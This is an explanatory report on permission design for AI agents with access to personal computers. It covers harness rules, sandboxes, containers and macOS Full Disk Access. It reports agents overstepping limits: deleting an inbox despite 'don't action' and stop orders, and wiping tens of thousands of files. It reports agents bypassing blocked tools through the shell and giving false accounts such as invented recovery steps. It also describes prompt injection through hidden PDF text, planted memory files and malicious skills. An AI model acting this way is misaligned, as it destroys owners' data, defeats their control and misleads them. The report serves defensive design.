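# Permission design for consumer AI agents with full access to a personal computer

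## What an agent on a home computer can reach

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop, choosing its own steps. An agent asked to sort out a messy folder lists the contents, moves the files and reports back, whereas a chatbot would only give advice. Many hobbyists now run agents on their own computers, where the agent can usually read, change, delete and send whatever its owner can. Permission design means deciding how much of this access the agent should have, which actions need the owner's consent first, and how the owner can recover when an action goes wrong.

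Hobbyists run programs such as OpenClaw, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code and Codex are chiefly for programming, but both can run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system that can start almost any program. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." On a home computer, a shell command can delete a photo library as easily as it can rename a file.

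OpenClaw is a free, open-source personal assistant that Peter Steinberger developed, at first under the name Clawdbot. *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026) lists sending emails, reading messages and making restaurant reservations among its uses. The owner installs a program called the Gateway, which stays running on the computer and links the agent to chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Signal, so the owner can text it jobs from anywhere. The OpenClaw project pitches it to people who want such an assistant without relying on a hosted service. The Gateway itself runs on the owner's computer, but an owner who connects it to a model from Anthropic or OpenAI still sends that company whatever the agent reads. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of Reddit posts about OpenClaw, reports that users also like getting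 time back. By August 2026, nine months after its release, the program had more than 370,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, which measure interest rather than installations. A non-profit foundation now runs the project, and version 2.0 made the program easier to install (InfoQ, *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents*, 2026).

### One request, step by step

Suppose the owner sends the agent the message "tidy my downloads and email the invoices". To do this, the model requests tool calls, each of which is a single action such as reading a file or sending a message. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, runs these calls and can block them or ask the user first. The steps below follow the execution model for OpenClaw and similar agents in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026).

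1. The Gateway receives the message and checks whether the sender is someone who may give the agent orders. It is easy to forget that this is a control at all, but anybody who gets past it has the agent's full reach at their disposal.
2. The harness gathers the text that the model will work from, known as its context: the message, the earlier conversation, notes the agent has saved about its owner, and descriptions of the available tools. The owner can act here by leaving tools out. An agent with no route to the mail account cannot send the wrong email, though it cannot do half of this job either.
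3. The model returns a tool call, say a request to list the Downloads folder. Nothing has happened yet, because the model's output is only text. The harness can run the call, refuse it, apply a rule that the owner set earlier, show the owner an approval prompt, or pass the call to a second model for review.
4. The harness runs the command, and the operating system checks whether the account behind it has the necessary rights. Normally that account is the owner's and the command goes through. A sandbox, an enclosure that the operating system enforces, would stop it at the edge.
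5. The file names go back into the context and the loop returns to step 3. To find out which PDFs are invoices, the model has to open them, so text that strangers wrote now sits beside the owner's instruction.
6. The model asks for changes: new folders, moved files, perhaps the deletion of what look like duplicates. Before each change the harness can save a copy of the file, or it can hold all the changes apart from the real files until the owner accepts them.
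7. The model asks to send the email. This is the last moment at which a control can help, since no setting on the home computer will fetch a message back from someone else's inbox.
8. The model signals that it has finished, and the harness sends the owner a closing report. How much of the work in between the owner sees depends on the settings. A full log at least lets them find out later what went wrong.

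The request leaves open who should get the invoices and whether tidying includes deleting things. The model guesses both unless it stops to ask. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) describes an agent that took an order to organize and archive old emails as permission to delete them.

Telling the agent never to delete anything adds a sentence to the context at step 2, but nothing at steps 3 or 4 enforces it. Pirch and colleagues point out that such instructions only guide the model, and that text arriving later can override them. Instructions can also be lost when a long conversation fills the context. Claude Code then replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may not survive. Training the model to behave has a related weakness. *Systems Security Foundations for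 Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a guard that correctly refuses 99% of the time, where an attacker needs only the remaining 1%. A check in the harness or the operating system can have bugs, but it does not depend on the model behaving correctly.

### Whose rights the agent uses

The operating system lets so much through at step 4 because desktop systems inherited their protection model from computers that many people shared. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) names multiple use as its key concern. One of its examples is an airline that lets a reservation clerk cancel a booking but may not want the same clerk to print the passenger list. Windows, macOS and Linux can all keep one person's account out of another person's private files, but they place far fewer restrictions between programs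 that the same person runs.

An agent with full access to a home computer has ambient authority, meaning it can use whatever its user can without anyone granting that access for the task. When a program requests an operation on a file, the system checks whose account the program runs under. A PDF converter can therefore delete the owner's tax returns, although converting PDFs never requires it. In a capability system, the main alternative, a program can act only on objects for which it holds an unforgeable token. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defends that design against its critics and concludes that the access lists it would replace have two flaws. An outsider can trick a program into misusing authority it holds, and a user cannot start a new program with only the rights it needs.

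Phones restrict apps more than desktops do. Android and iOS isolate each app, and an app that wants the contacts or the camera has to declare this and get the user's permission. Desktops have adopted a little of this. Alpert (2025), in *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop*, notes that a program needs separate permission to record the screen, but adds that an owner who wants an agent to operate the computer has to turn off most such protections. Alpert would like to allow access to everything except the password manager, the bank and a few files of access keys, but found no good way to set that up on a desktop. Separate user accounts would give a real boundary, but in practice people do all their work under one. Codex was a partial exception even then, since by default it ran commands in a sandbox without network access and could write only inside the project folder.

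Saltzer and Schroeder also set out eight design principles, two of which matter most here. Least privilege means that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their first argument for it is that a program with less access can do less damage by accident. Complete mediation means that the system must check every access to every object for authority. They were wary of systems that remember the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since, and the same worry applies to any "don't ask again" button.

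Ambient authority plainly violates least privilege. Whether it also violates complete mediation is less obvious, because the operating system does check each time a program opens a file. But that check only establishes that the owner may open the file. It cannot determine whether a task such as tidying the Downloads folder requires opening it.

### When the program chooses its own actions

People have put up with this for decades, mostly without disaster, because ordinary programs are predictable. The PDF converter could delete the tax returns, but unless it is malicious or badly broken, its code contains no instruction to do so. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast agents with Android apps, which generally have a fixed set of tasks. An app's developer can list the permissions it needs, and an analyst can compare the list with the code.

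An agent has no fixed code to compare, since the model in effect writes a new program for each request. Their example is an agent working in GitLab, a website for managing software projects. If the user asks it to post a comment on issue 745, it needs to open that page and write in one box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, it no longer needs to write anything. The right privileges depend on the task, so they can't be determined until the user states it, and they change with the next message. For the request about the downloads, the agent would need something like permission to read and move files in one folder and send mail to one address, which nobody could have specified in a settings file at installation.

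Complete mediation gets harder too. A model renaming ten thousand files will often write a short script and request permission to run it. The harness can then check only one tool call, while the operating system can check each of the ten thousand file operations but has no information about their purpose. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the same gap in agents that work through the screen. Rules about individual clicks and keystrokes break easily, while rules about what the user wants may not correspond to any concrete action that the system can check.

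An agent on a home computer also reads text written by strangers. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page, message or file, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. A PDF in the Downloads folder, for example, might contain a line of white text on a white background with instructions to send the whole folder to an outside address. The attacker needs no password or operating system flaw, because the agent already has the owner's rights. Pirch and colleagues examined OpenClaw and three similar agents and found that all four put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context. Agents can't ignore every outside instruction, because, as Christodorescu and colleagues note, they need some of them, such as those in a tool's documentation, to do their job.

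An agent often works unwatched and can take dozens of actions before its owner next looks at the phone, so the owner may not see a mistake happen, as they would if they dragged the wrong folder to the bin themselves. OpenClaw can also wake up on a schedule without being messaged. One user in the study by Ma and colleagues discovered that theirs was doing so 48 times a day, with a charge for each check. According to *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), the program also updates its own files of memories and behavioural settings and loads them at every session. An instruction planted in those files can still steer the agent days later.

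### What is different at home

In a company with an IT department, the person who uses a computer usually does not set its permissions or look after its backups. Saltzer and Schroeder called the principle of dividing control this way separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys, held by different people, still protects what it guards after any single accident, deception or breach of trust. At home, the owner alone installs the agent, decides what it may touch, answers its prompts and has to notice when something is missing. The disk holds family photographs, tax papers and saved passwords, some of which exist nowhere else. The agent can also reach a backup drive if the owner leaves it plugged in.

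The user may know little about computers. Zheng and colleagues describe a growing group of OpenClaw users, including students and office workers, who often lack the expertise to recognise an attack and are more likely to lose data through a wrong setting. In another of their principles, psychological acceptability, Saltzer and Schroeder argued that people make errors when they have to translate their idea of what needs protecting into a very different language. For example, OpenClaw users who want to keep the agent away from their own files have to start with a setting named agents.defaults.sandbox.mode.

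OpenClaw gives its agent wide access by default. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* describes the standard installation as an assistant for one trusted operator, with sandboxing off and commands running on the host computer without asking for approval. Owners who want stricter limits must choose them. This position is defensible, since an assistant with no access would be useless. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Goldman that the fundamental tension in these systems is that more access makes them both more interesting and more dangerous.

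Ma and colleagues analysed 73,093 Reddit posts about OpenClaw. Autonomy was the value that came up most often, in 19.9% of posts, and users mostly felt they were getting it. In posts about what the agent may access and who controls that access, users' concerns were met only 44.4% of the time. Yet in a sample of 40 excerpts from posts about autonomous operation, the researchers found people expanding the agent's access rather than reducing it. One user was arranging a phone number and a funded debit card for the agent. The percentages are rough because a language model did most of the coding, and they describe people keen enough to post about OpenClaw on Reddit, so they can't be generalised to all owners. Still, a control that relies on the owner wanting a less capable agent probably works against the reason they installed it.

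### Limits, confirmations and undo

The eight steps use three kinds of control. The first, a limit, keeps something out of the agent's reach whatever the model outputs. Examples are running the agent in a sandbox and leaving a mail account unconnected. A limit needs none of the owner's attention while the agent works, but someone has to set it in advance, often before anyone knows what the next task will need.

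A confirmation holds a particular action until it is approved or denied. The owner can decide on the spot through an approval prompt, or ahead of time through a standing rule, which is an allow, ask or never decision that the harness applies to later actions. A second model, called an automated reviewer, can also allow or block actions in the owner's place. Confirmations suit the action better than a limit set months earlier, but their value depends on the judgement behind each decision.

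Undo reverses an action after it happens, so it can correct mistakes that no rule anticipated. It works only if the computer has kept an earlier copy of whatever was changed. Claude Code, for instance, saves a file's contents before editing it, but Anthropic notes that these checkpoints cover only file changes and cannot reverse actions on remote systems. Undo is enough if the agent puts holiday photographs in the wrong folder, but preventing it from emailing invoices to the wrong person requires a limit on where it can send mail, or a prompt that the owner actually reads before the email is sent.

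## How agents have damaged personal computers

Most of what is known about agents damaging people's files comes from the users who lost them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), the first systematic study of the problem, examined 290 public reports dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Users filed 205 of them as issues on GitHub, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software flaws. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports, Codex for 61, and eleven other programs for the rest. The study excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

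Of the reports, 158 are classed as incidents, meaning confirmed harm. Another 49 are exploits, in which somebody demonstrated a way to attack, and 83 are weaknesses, which are flaws with no demonstrated harm. The percentages that follow cover the 207 incidents and exploits, excluding any for which the relevant fact is unknown.

Overwriting was the most common kind of damage (44%), followed by deletion (39%) and leaked secrets (17%). Replacing a finished file with placeholder text destroys its contents as thoroughly as deleting it, though overwriting gets less attention. In 42% of reports, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on to system files, the user's other files, or secrets such as access keys.

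The loss was permanent in 40% of reports (total in 23% and partial in 17%). In 31%, the damage was easy to repair, for example with Git, a program that keeps the history of a software project. In the remaining 29%, repair took substantial effort. Home users rarely keep personal files such as photographs in Git, so they would probably recover less than these figures suggest.

Users can't rely on an agent to tell them when something has gone wrong. In 68% of incident reports the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, in 21% it acknowledged the harm and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented recovery steps. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of reports, but that figure is probably too high because people don't post about losses they haven't noticed.

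These reports don't show how often agents fail, because people don't file reports when a task goes well. The 97 reports about Claude Code may only reflect how many people use it. The sample also leans heavily towards programmers. An agent first labelled most of the reports, though the researchers reviewed its output. The study is most useful as a catalogue of the ways agents fail, which is what someone choosing controls needs first.

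### Model, harness and user

Zhong and colleagues traced the damage to the model in 168 reports, the harness in 218 and the user in 105. The counts overlap because damage usually takes more than one failure. The model requests a bad command, the harness doesn't block it, and the user has approved it or turned off approval prompts.

| Where | What went wrong | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
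| Model | Wrong action | 130 | Deleting files when the user asked to rename them |
| Model | Instruction not followed | 56 | Acknowledging a rule, then ignoring it |
| Model | Prompt injection | 21 | Following orders planted in a web page |
| Harness | Guardrail failed | 147 | Blocking the file-reading tool but not a shell command that reads the same file |
| Harness | Policy too rigid | 130 | Allowing every change inside a project, including to files that hold passwords |
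| User | Everything approved in advance | 80 | Turning on "YOLO mode", which runs all actions without asking |
| User | Prompt too uninformative | 31 | Approving a script without seeing what is inside it |

The most common guardrail failure, with 77 reports, was restricting the harness's own tools but not the shell. A harness can block the model from deleting a file with the built-in tool, but the model can then delete it with the shell command rm. Some harnesses also filter shell commands, but this failed in 52 reports because there are many ways to delete a file and a filter has to recognise all of them. Sandboxes were involved in 41 reports. Some blocked legitimate work until the user turned them off, and others contained valuable files that the agent could still access.

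Overly strict settings also caused damage indirectly. A user of the programming agent Cursor turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and it later deleted 90% of the project.

The finding that the harness is to blame more often than the model should be treated with some caution, because nearly half the reports describe exploits or weaknesses, and people who write those up are usually looking for holes in the harness. The share of blame given to users is arguably too high as well. People who approved everything in advance were avoiding hundreds of prompts per session, which are likely to cause approval fatigue, the tendency to approve without reading. The harness also decides what a prompt displays.

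### The inbox

In early 2026, Summer Yue was running the agent OpenClaw on a Mac mini. She is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where her job is to make AI systems do what people intend. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that she had tried OpenClaw on a test inbox for weeks and that it had worked.

Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that while the agent was archiving old mail from other accounts, Yue asked it to check her personal inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to." The large inbox filled the agent's context. The harness then compacted the context, replacing the earlier material with a shorter version, and the agent started deleting. Yue twice told it to stop, in different words, but it continued until she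 ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes by hand.

All of this comes from Yue's own posts on X. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the account to her and says only that the agent "attempted" to delete emails. Goldman says it deleted the entire inbox, while The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* says it "began deleting emails from her inbox". There is little reason to doubt the basic story, since it embarrassed Yue, who called it a "rookie mistake".

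The cause is less certain. Yue says compaction removed the instruction, but the model could also have failed to follow an instruction that was still in its context.

### The 48,000 files

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted most of a working project on a Windows computer. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the project as software for analysing historical stock-options data, and notes that the agent had done most of its other jobs successfully. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, gives the most detail on the one that failed:

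1. The developer asked the agent to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the project.
2. The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a replacement that would delete the old copy.
3. The old copy contained 614 junctions. A junction looks like an ordinary folder in Windows, but it leads to a folder somewhere else on the disk.
4. The script did not delete the junctions themselves. It went through them and deleted what was on the other side, which was the live project.
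5. After 103 seconds the script had finished. Its log listed 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The developer counts the remaining 48,218 as live files.
6. The agent told the developer to stop and read, because it had broken something.

The script deleted more than 500 files a second, too fast for anyone to step in. An approval prompt might not have helped either, since the developer did want the old mirror gone and the mistake was in how the script handled junctions. The deletions also reached the folder where Git stored the project's history, which could otherwise have been used to undo the damage, and the developer admitted to having no current copy on another machine.

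The account depends on the developer's post and reading of the log, except for how junctions work, which is undisputed. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the post has since disappeared. SC Media UK presents the loss as fact, but its source is TechRadar, whose headline includes the word "allegedly".

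### The backup

In August 2026, a Reddit user asked Claude Opus 5, then a new Anthropic model, to create a backup. By the user's account, the model put the backup in the wrong place, then wiped the entire drive and replied, "Sorry, typo."

The command in the user's screenshots would do slightly less damage. Rocky (2026) points out in *Claude Opus 5 backup glitched and straight-up deleted users’ folders!* that it targets the user's profile folder and leaves Windows and the installed programs alone. The computer would still start, but the profile folder holds the desktop, documents, downloads and pictures, which the user can't reinstall. The command, rm -rf, deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation or using the Recycle Bin.

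Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* suggests that the agent mistook an unfamiliar path for the misplaced backup and tried to clean it up. The agent was apparently using a Unix-style shell on Windows, where a path that normally begins C:\Users appears as /c/Users. This explanation fits the command in the screenshots, but the reporter inferred it, and the screenshots don't show why the model chose that folder. The claim about how much the user permanently lost also relies on the post.

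### Four causes that need different controls

In a **misread task**, the agent pursues the wrong goal. Zhong and colleagues count 76 such reports, including some of agents deleting files they were supposed to archive. A sandbox gives little protection, because the agent needs access to those files to do its work. The owner knows what the request meant, so it helps if the agent asks before starting, or if the owner can review the changes before they become final. Zhong and colleagues built an experimental file system for that kind of review.

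In a **technical slip**, the agent has the right goal but gets the command wrong. Asking about the plan doesn't help, because the plan is fine. Zhong and colleagues classify 27 reports as incorrect tool use. In one, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the home directory instead, because the shell treats "~" as shorthand for that directory. Willison (2025) quotes a similar command from Claude Code that listed three project folders for deletion but accidentally included the home directory too, which wiped most of a user's Mac. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports another such loss. The case of the 48,000 files was also a technical slip. The controls that work against slips are a boundary that keeps a wrong path from reaching anything valuable and a backup that the agent cannot alter or delete, neither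 of which depends on anyone spotting the error.

**Overreach** is an action beyond what the user's task called for, whether or not the agent was allowed to take it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, distinguishes it from prompt injection because the agent itself initiates the extra action, with no attacker involved. Zhong and colleagues count 50 reports of agents exceeding the scope of a task. One agent, asked to find a file in a project, searched the whole home directory. Yue's agent clearly overreached when it acted on her inbox, since she had asked only for suggestions. Limiting the agent's access to what the task needs prevents overreach, and an approval prompt can catch it if the owner notices that the action goes beyond the request.

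**Prompt injection**, unlike the other three, involves an attacker. Someone who plants instructions in a web page can keep rewording them until the model follows them, and can make the resulting action look routine in a permission prompt. Attackers can also use malicious skills, which are add-ons for an agent. Injection appears in only 21 of the 290 reports, but its consequences include lasting access to the computer for the attacker and leaked secrets, which restoring files cannot undo. The most dependable protection is to deny the agent access to secrets, and to ways of sending them out, while it reads material from strangers.

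Real cases can be hard to assign to a single kind of failure. Zhong and colleagues' counts for wrong goal, wrong scope and incorrect tool use add up to 153 across 130 reports, so some reports have more than one label. The agent that deleted the profile folder may have got a path wrong, or it may have overreached by starting to clean up when it only had to make a backup. Owners can't know in advance which kind of failure will occur, so they have good reason to use more than one kind of control.

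### Why a typed instruction is not a limit

Telling an agent never to repeat a mistake does not always stop it, though this is most people's first instinct after a bad experience. Zhong and colleagues found 56 reports in which a model did not follow a user's explicit instruction. In 38 of them, the model ignored the instruction. One agent wrote that it gets absorbed in the problem and doesn't stop to check the rules.

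In 28 reports, some of which also involve ignored instructions, compaction had removed the instruction from the agent's context. Every email or file the agent opens takes up space in the context, so large jobs are most at risk. Compaction usually keeps the main task, because the agent needs it to continue, but can drop a condition such as "wait for my approval". Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model alone can't solve this, because no model can follow an instruction that is no longer in its context.

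Compaction also makes careful testing misleading. A small test inbox may never fill the context, so weeks of good behaviour there are weak evidence of how the agent will handle years of real mail. If Yue's explanation is right, her trial could have exposed the problem only if the test inbox was large enough to trigger compaction.

After the deletions, OpenClaw's agent saved Yue's rule in MEMORY.md, a file whose contents survive compaction. The model can still ignore the rule, because it is only a text instruction.

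Commenters told Yue about a plain "stop" command that, according to Tom's Hardware, is hard-coded into OpenClaw, so the program itself can act on it without leaving the decision to the model. Yue had phrased her orders differently. Yan concludes from her case that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary, and adds that a person who steps in after the agent has started may be too late. If Yue's mail account had let the agent read messages but not delete or move them, she would not have lost any email when the agent lost her instruction.

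## Limiting what the agent can reach

A read-only connection protects an inbox because the mail provider rejects any attempt to delete mail, whatever text is in the agent's context. Limits on a home computer differ mainly in how far from the model they are enforced. Settings inside the harness are the closest. Sandboxes, containers and separate user accounts are further away, enforced by the operating system, and a virtual machine or a second computer is further still. Limits enforced further from the model generally protect better, but they take the owner more work to set up.

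### Rules inside the harness

Every harness has its own tools for reading, writing and searching files. A tool policy is a set of rules about these tools, such as asking before changing a file or refusing anything outside the project folder. The harness comes with a policy, so the owner has very little to set up. The policy doesn't cover shell commands, because the operating system carries those out. Most harnesses therefore add a filter, which compares the text of each command with a list of patterns and allows it, refuses it or asks the owner.

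Zhong and colleagues, whose incident reports included many failures of both kinds of rule, also compared the default settings of six programming harnesses.

| Harness | Built-in tools inside the project | Built-in tools outside the project | Default rules on shell commands | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask before writing | Ask | About 150 | Off until the user turns it on |
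| Codex | Allow | Ask before reading, refuse writing | 120 | On, but offers to rerun failed commands outside it |
| OpenCode | Allow | Ask | 10 | None |
| Gemini CLI | Ask before writing | Refuse | 75 | Off until the user turns it on |
| Cursor | Allow | Allow | None | On, but offers to rerun failed commands outside it |
| VS Code Copilot | Ask before writing | Refuse | 122 | Off until the user turns it on |

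Gemini CLI and Copilot appear to have the strictest tool policies, since their built-in tools cannot access files outside the project. But neither turns on its sandbox by default, so a shell command can still open those files unless the filter catches it or the owner declines a prompt. Cursor has the loosest tool policy of the six and no default filter, but its shell commands start in a sandbox. When comparing harnesses, it makes sense to check the sandbox column first.

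Filters miss alternative commands, and they are also unreliable because the text of a command doesn't determine its effect. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent building a program from parts, one of which an attacker has tampered with. The build command looks routine, but while it runs, the tampered part reads the owner's access key. Longer lists of rules don't solve this, and Codex's 120 rules already take up 4,700 lines of code.

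A filter is still worth leaving on. It can catch mistakes, since a model that gets a path wrong will often use the most common deletion command. It is a poor defence against an attacker, or against a model that tries another method when the harness blocks the first.

Both kinds of rule also depend on the harness being secure. In all four of the OpenClaw-style agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, the code that controls file access runs with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who takes over one probably controls the other too. Within months of its release, OpenClaw had more than 100 entries in the public register of software flaws, five of them critical.

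### Operating-system sandboxes

With a sandbox, the operating system checks each file operation as it happens, regardless of how the model worded the command or which program the command started. On Linux, harnesses mostly use Landlock or Bubblewrap. Landlock is a feature of the kernel, the core of the operating system, that lets a program give up access to parts of the disk for itself and everything it starts. Bubblewrap runs a program with a restricted view of the disk that contains only the folders on a list. macOS has its own sandbox, which Claude Code and Codex can both use.

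A sandbox that allowed writing only in the mirror folder would probably have prevented the reported loss of 48,000 files, because the system checks a file's actual location even when the file is reached through a junction.

The agent can still reach everything inside the sandbox, including any password file stored there. Sandboxes for programming agents tend to restrict writing more than reading, because programming tools read settings from all over the disk. An owner worried about tax papers should check that the sandbox stops the agent from reading them as well as changing them.

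Turning on a sandbox often takes one setting, but more trouble comes later, when jobs fail. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes blocking software tests, builds and access to the graphics processor. Bubblewrap fixes the visible folders at launch, and a running program can add Landlock restrictions but not remove them. If a job needs another folder, the owner has to change the settings and run the failed work again. Codex and Cursor offer to rerun the failed command without the sandbox, which is quicker but removes the limits from the commands that tried to exceed them.

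### Containers and separate accounts

A container gives a program its own set of files, and the program can open the owner's files only in folders that the owner has connected. Docker is the best-known software for this, and Gemini CLI uses it for its optional sandbox. An owner can put all of OpenClaw in a container, including the harness, so that a flaw in the harness doesn't expose the rest of the disk. Pirch and colleagues call this kind of arrangement a wrapper, and one of the four agents they studied, Nvidia's NemoClaw, uses one. The wrapper did not guarantee safety, and they concluded that running such agents securely requires detailed knowledge of the system and careful configuration.

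An agent in a container can still damage the connected folders, and it can normally use the internet. An owner who connects the entire home folder gets little benefit from the container. Someone new to Docker will probably need an evening to learn it. On Mac and Windows computers, containers usually run Linux, so the agent also can't operate the owner's ordinary apps.

A separate user account needs no extra software and takes a few minutes to create. The owner installs the agent there and passes files to it through a shared folder. The agent then can't use the owner's browser logins or saved passwords. It can still use the internet and read any file that all users can read, so a carefully configured container is in some respects a stronger boundary.

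Whether a second account really hides the first user's files depends on the system:

- **Windows** keeps a standard account out of other people's user folders, but an administrator can get in with a click. The agent's account should therefore be a standard one.
- **macOS** closes the Desktop, Documents, Downloads and Pictures folders to other accounts. Files saved loose at the top of the home folder may still be readable.
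- **Linux** varies. Ubuntu, one of the most popular versions, began making new home folders private only in 2021, and a computer upgraded from an older version may keep the open setting.

Account restrictions often don't apply to external drives, which can include the backup drive. The owner can test the restrictions by signing in to the agent's account and trying to open a family photograph.

Microsoft has built a version of the separate account into Windows 11. In the agent workspace, which it previewed in late 2025, an agent runs under its own account and in its own desktop session while the owner keeps working. Mills (2026), in *Windows 11 AI Consent Now Required for Agent File Access*, reports that since December 2025 each agent has needed the owner's explicit consent to open personal files. The consent covers six personal folders together, so an owner who wants an agent to tidy Downloads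 must also give it access to Documents and Pictures.

In October 2026, Microsoft announced another container system for agents on Windows 11, in which a policy sets what each agent may do. Its post, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, acknowledges that customers can feel forced to choose between unrestricted access and tight restrictions. An agent that the owner starts from an ordinary command window, outside either system, still has the owner's full access.

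### Virtual machines and spare computers

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system and disk. An agent can delete everything inside it without harming the owner's real files, unless the owner has set up a shared folder. An attacker would need a flaw in the virtualisation software to get out. A container is easier to attack because it shares the host system's kernel. A virtual machine takes up a good deal of memory and disk space, though, and the owner has to keep a second operating system up to date. The agent also can't use the apps the owner has already signed in to.

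Running the agent on a spare computer keeps it away from the files on the user's main one. An old laptop is often enough, because the model usually runs in a data centre. But a separate computer doesn't protect online accounts that the agent can use. Summer Yue's agent ran on a Mac mini but could still delete her emails because she had connected it to her inbox. Folders synced through iCloud or Dropbox are also at risk, since a deletion on the spare computer spreads to the others. The agent may also be able to reach a backup drive on the same network, though putting the spare computer on the router's guest network usually prevents this.

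### Full Disk Access on a Mac

macOS asks for consent before an app opens certain folders, even if the user's account has the right to open them. An agent that runs as a command-line program has no window in which to ask. Eclectic Light's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025) explains that macOS then goes by the parent app, so a tool started from Terminal, the Mac's command window, depends on Terminal's permissions. Many people give Terminal a permission called Full Disk Access for this reason, and any agent they start from Terminal gets it too.

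Full Disk Access bypasses most of macOS's privacy checks. Apple's *If an app asks for Full Disk Access* (2026) warns that an app with this permission can read, change, delete and export messages, emails and photos without asking. The app can also reach "data from other user accounts", so running an agent in a second account doesn't protect the owner's files if the agent has this permission. Apple says the app can also browse websites as the owner, presumably because the browser's files keep the owner signed in. *The Reason Apple Doesn't Want You Handing Your Mac's Full Disk Access* (Bonnett, 2026) says the access extends to any connected drives.

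Apple created the full-access permission for backup apps. In October 2026 it told developers that it would add controls, citing the growing capability and autonomy of AI agents, according to Pogorelec's *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* (2026). According to Bonnett, Apple strongly advises against giving agents this access. Apple's support page, published on November 16, is milder and doesn't mention AI agents. It recommends choosing only the folders an app needs, and allowing full access only if the owner is certain that the app is trustworthy and needs it. Few household tasks require every file on the computer, so an agent will rarely need full access.

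The new controls are in macOS 27.3, which was still in beta in early December 2026. When the owner adds an app, the default button now leads to a choice of folders, according to *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026). To grant full access instead, the owner has to confirm each type of data separately and enter a password. Tsai, who develops Mac apps, complained that an app couldn't tell the system which folders it needed. The third beta seems to change this, as *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* (Pandey, 2026) reports that apps can now request specific sensitive folders. The prompts also show how many emails or messages the app could access, according to *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access* (Levytam, 2026). Tsai also wanted a read-only option. Without one, an owner who lets an agent summarise a folder also lets it delete the contents.

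Another new setting, System & App Protection Override, covers apps that control other apps. For example, an owner could let an agent control Mail but not Messages (example quoted in Hackett, 2026, *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*). The owner can also choose, for each app, whether the agent must ask first. Folder limits alone would not protect email, because an agent that can operate Mail can read the emails on the screen.

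Permissions that users granted before the update remain in effect. Someone who gave Terminal Full Disk Access years ago will see no new warning and has to look for the permission under Privacy & Security in System Settings. Apple tells users who want to narrow it to remove the app from the list, add it again and choose folders.

### Network addresses and passwords

Cutting off the network stops an agent from sending files to a stranger, whichever files it can read. The harness needs a connection to the model's provider, but the commands it runs can often do without one. The agent then can't search the web or install software, which rules out many jobs. A compromise is to allow connections only to listed addresses, but an attacker can still collect stolen data if the list includes a site where anyone can upload files or post messages.

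Online accounts need their own limits. The simplest is to give the agent separate accounts, such as its own email address, to which the owner forwards only what a job requires. If the agent has to work in the owner's account, a token is safer than a password. A token is a string of characters that replaces the password and can carry fewer rights. Google, for example, separates permission to read Gmail from permission to send, and a GitHub user can create a token that works for one project and expires on a set date. An expiry date limits the damage if the token leaks and ends access the owner has forgotten about. Setting up a token takes some time in unfamiliar settings pages, and the job stops when the token expires.

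Some services offer no such tokens and accept only the full password. For these, a program called a credential broker can hold the password and sign in for the agent, so the password never enters the model's context. The password-manager company 1Password announced such a broker for personal agents in October 2026, in *Introducing 1Password for AI Agents*. A broker keeps the agent from leaking a password, but it doesn't limit what the agent does once signed in, so the agent can still order the wrong thing from a shop.

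### Private data, strangers' text and a way out

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, coined the term "lethal trifecta" in 2025 for the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and the ability to send information out. If an agent has all three, a single malicious email can be enough to steal data, because models can't reliably distinguish planted instructions from the owner's. Removing any one of the three blocks the theft. An agent without private data has nothing to leak, one that reads only its owner's words receives no planted instructions, and one that can't send information out can't pass on what it finds.

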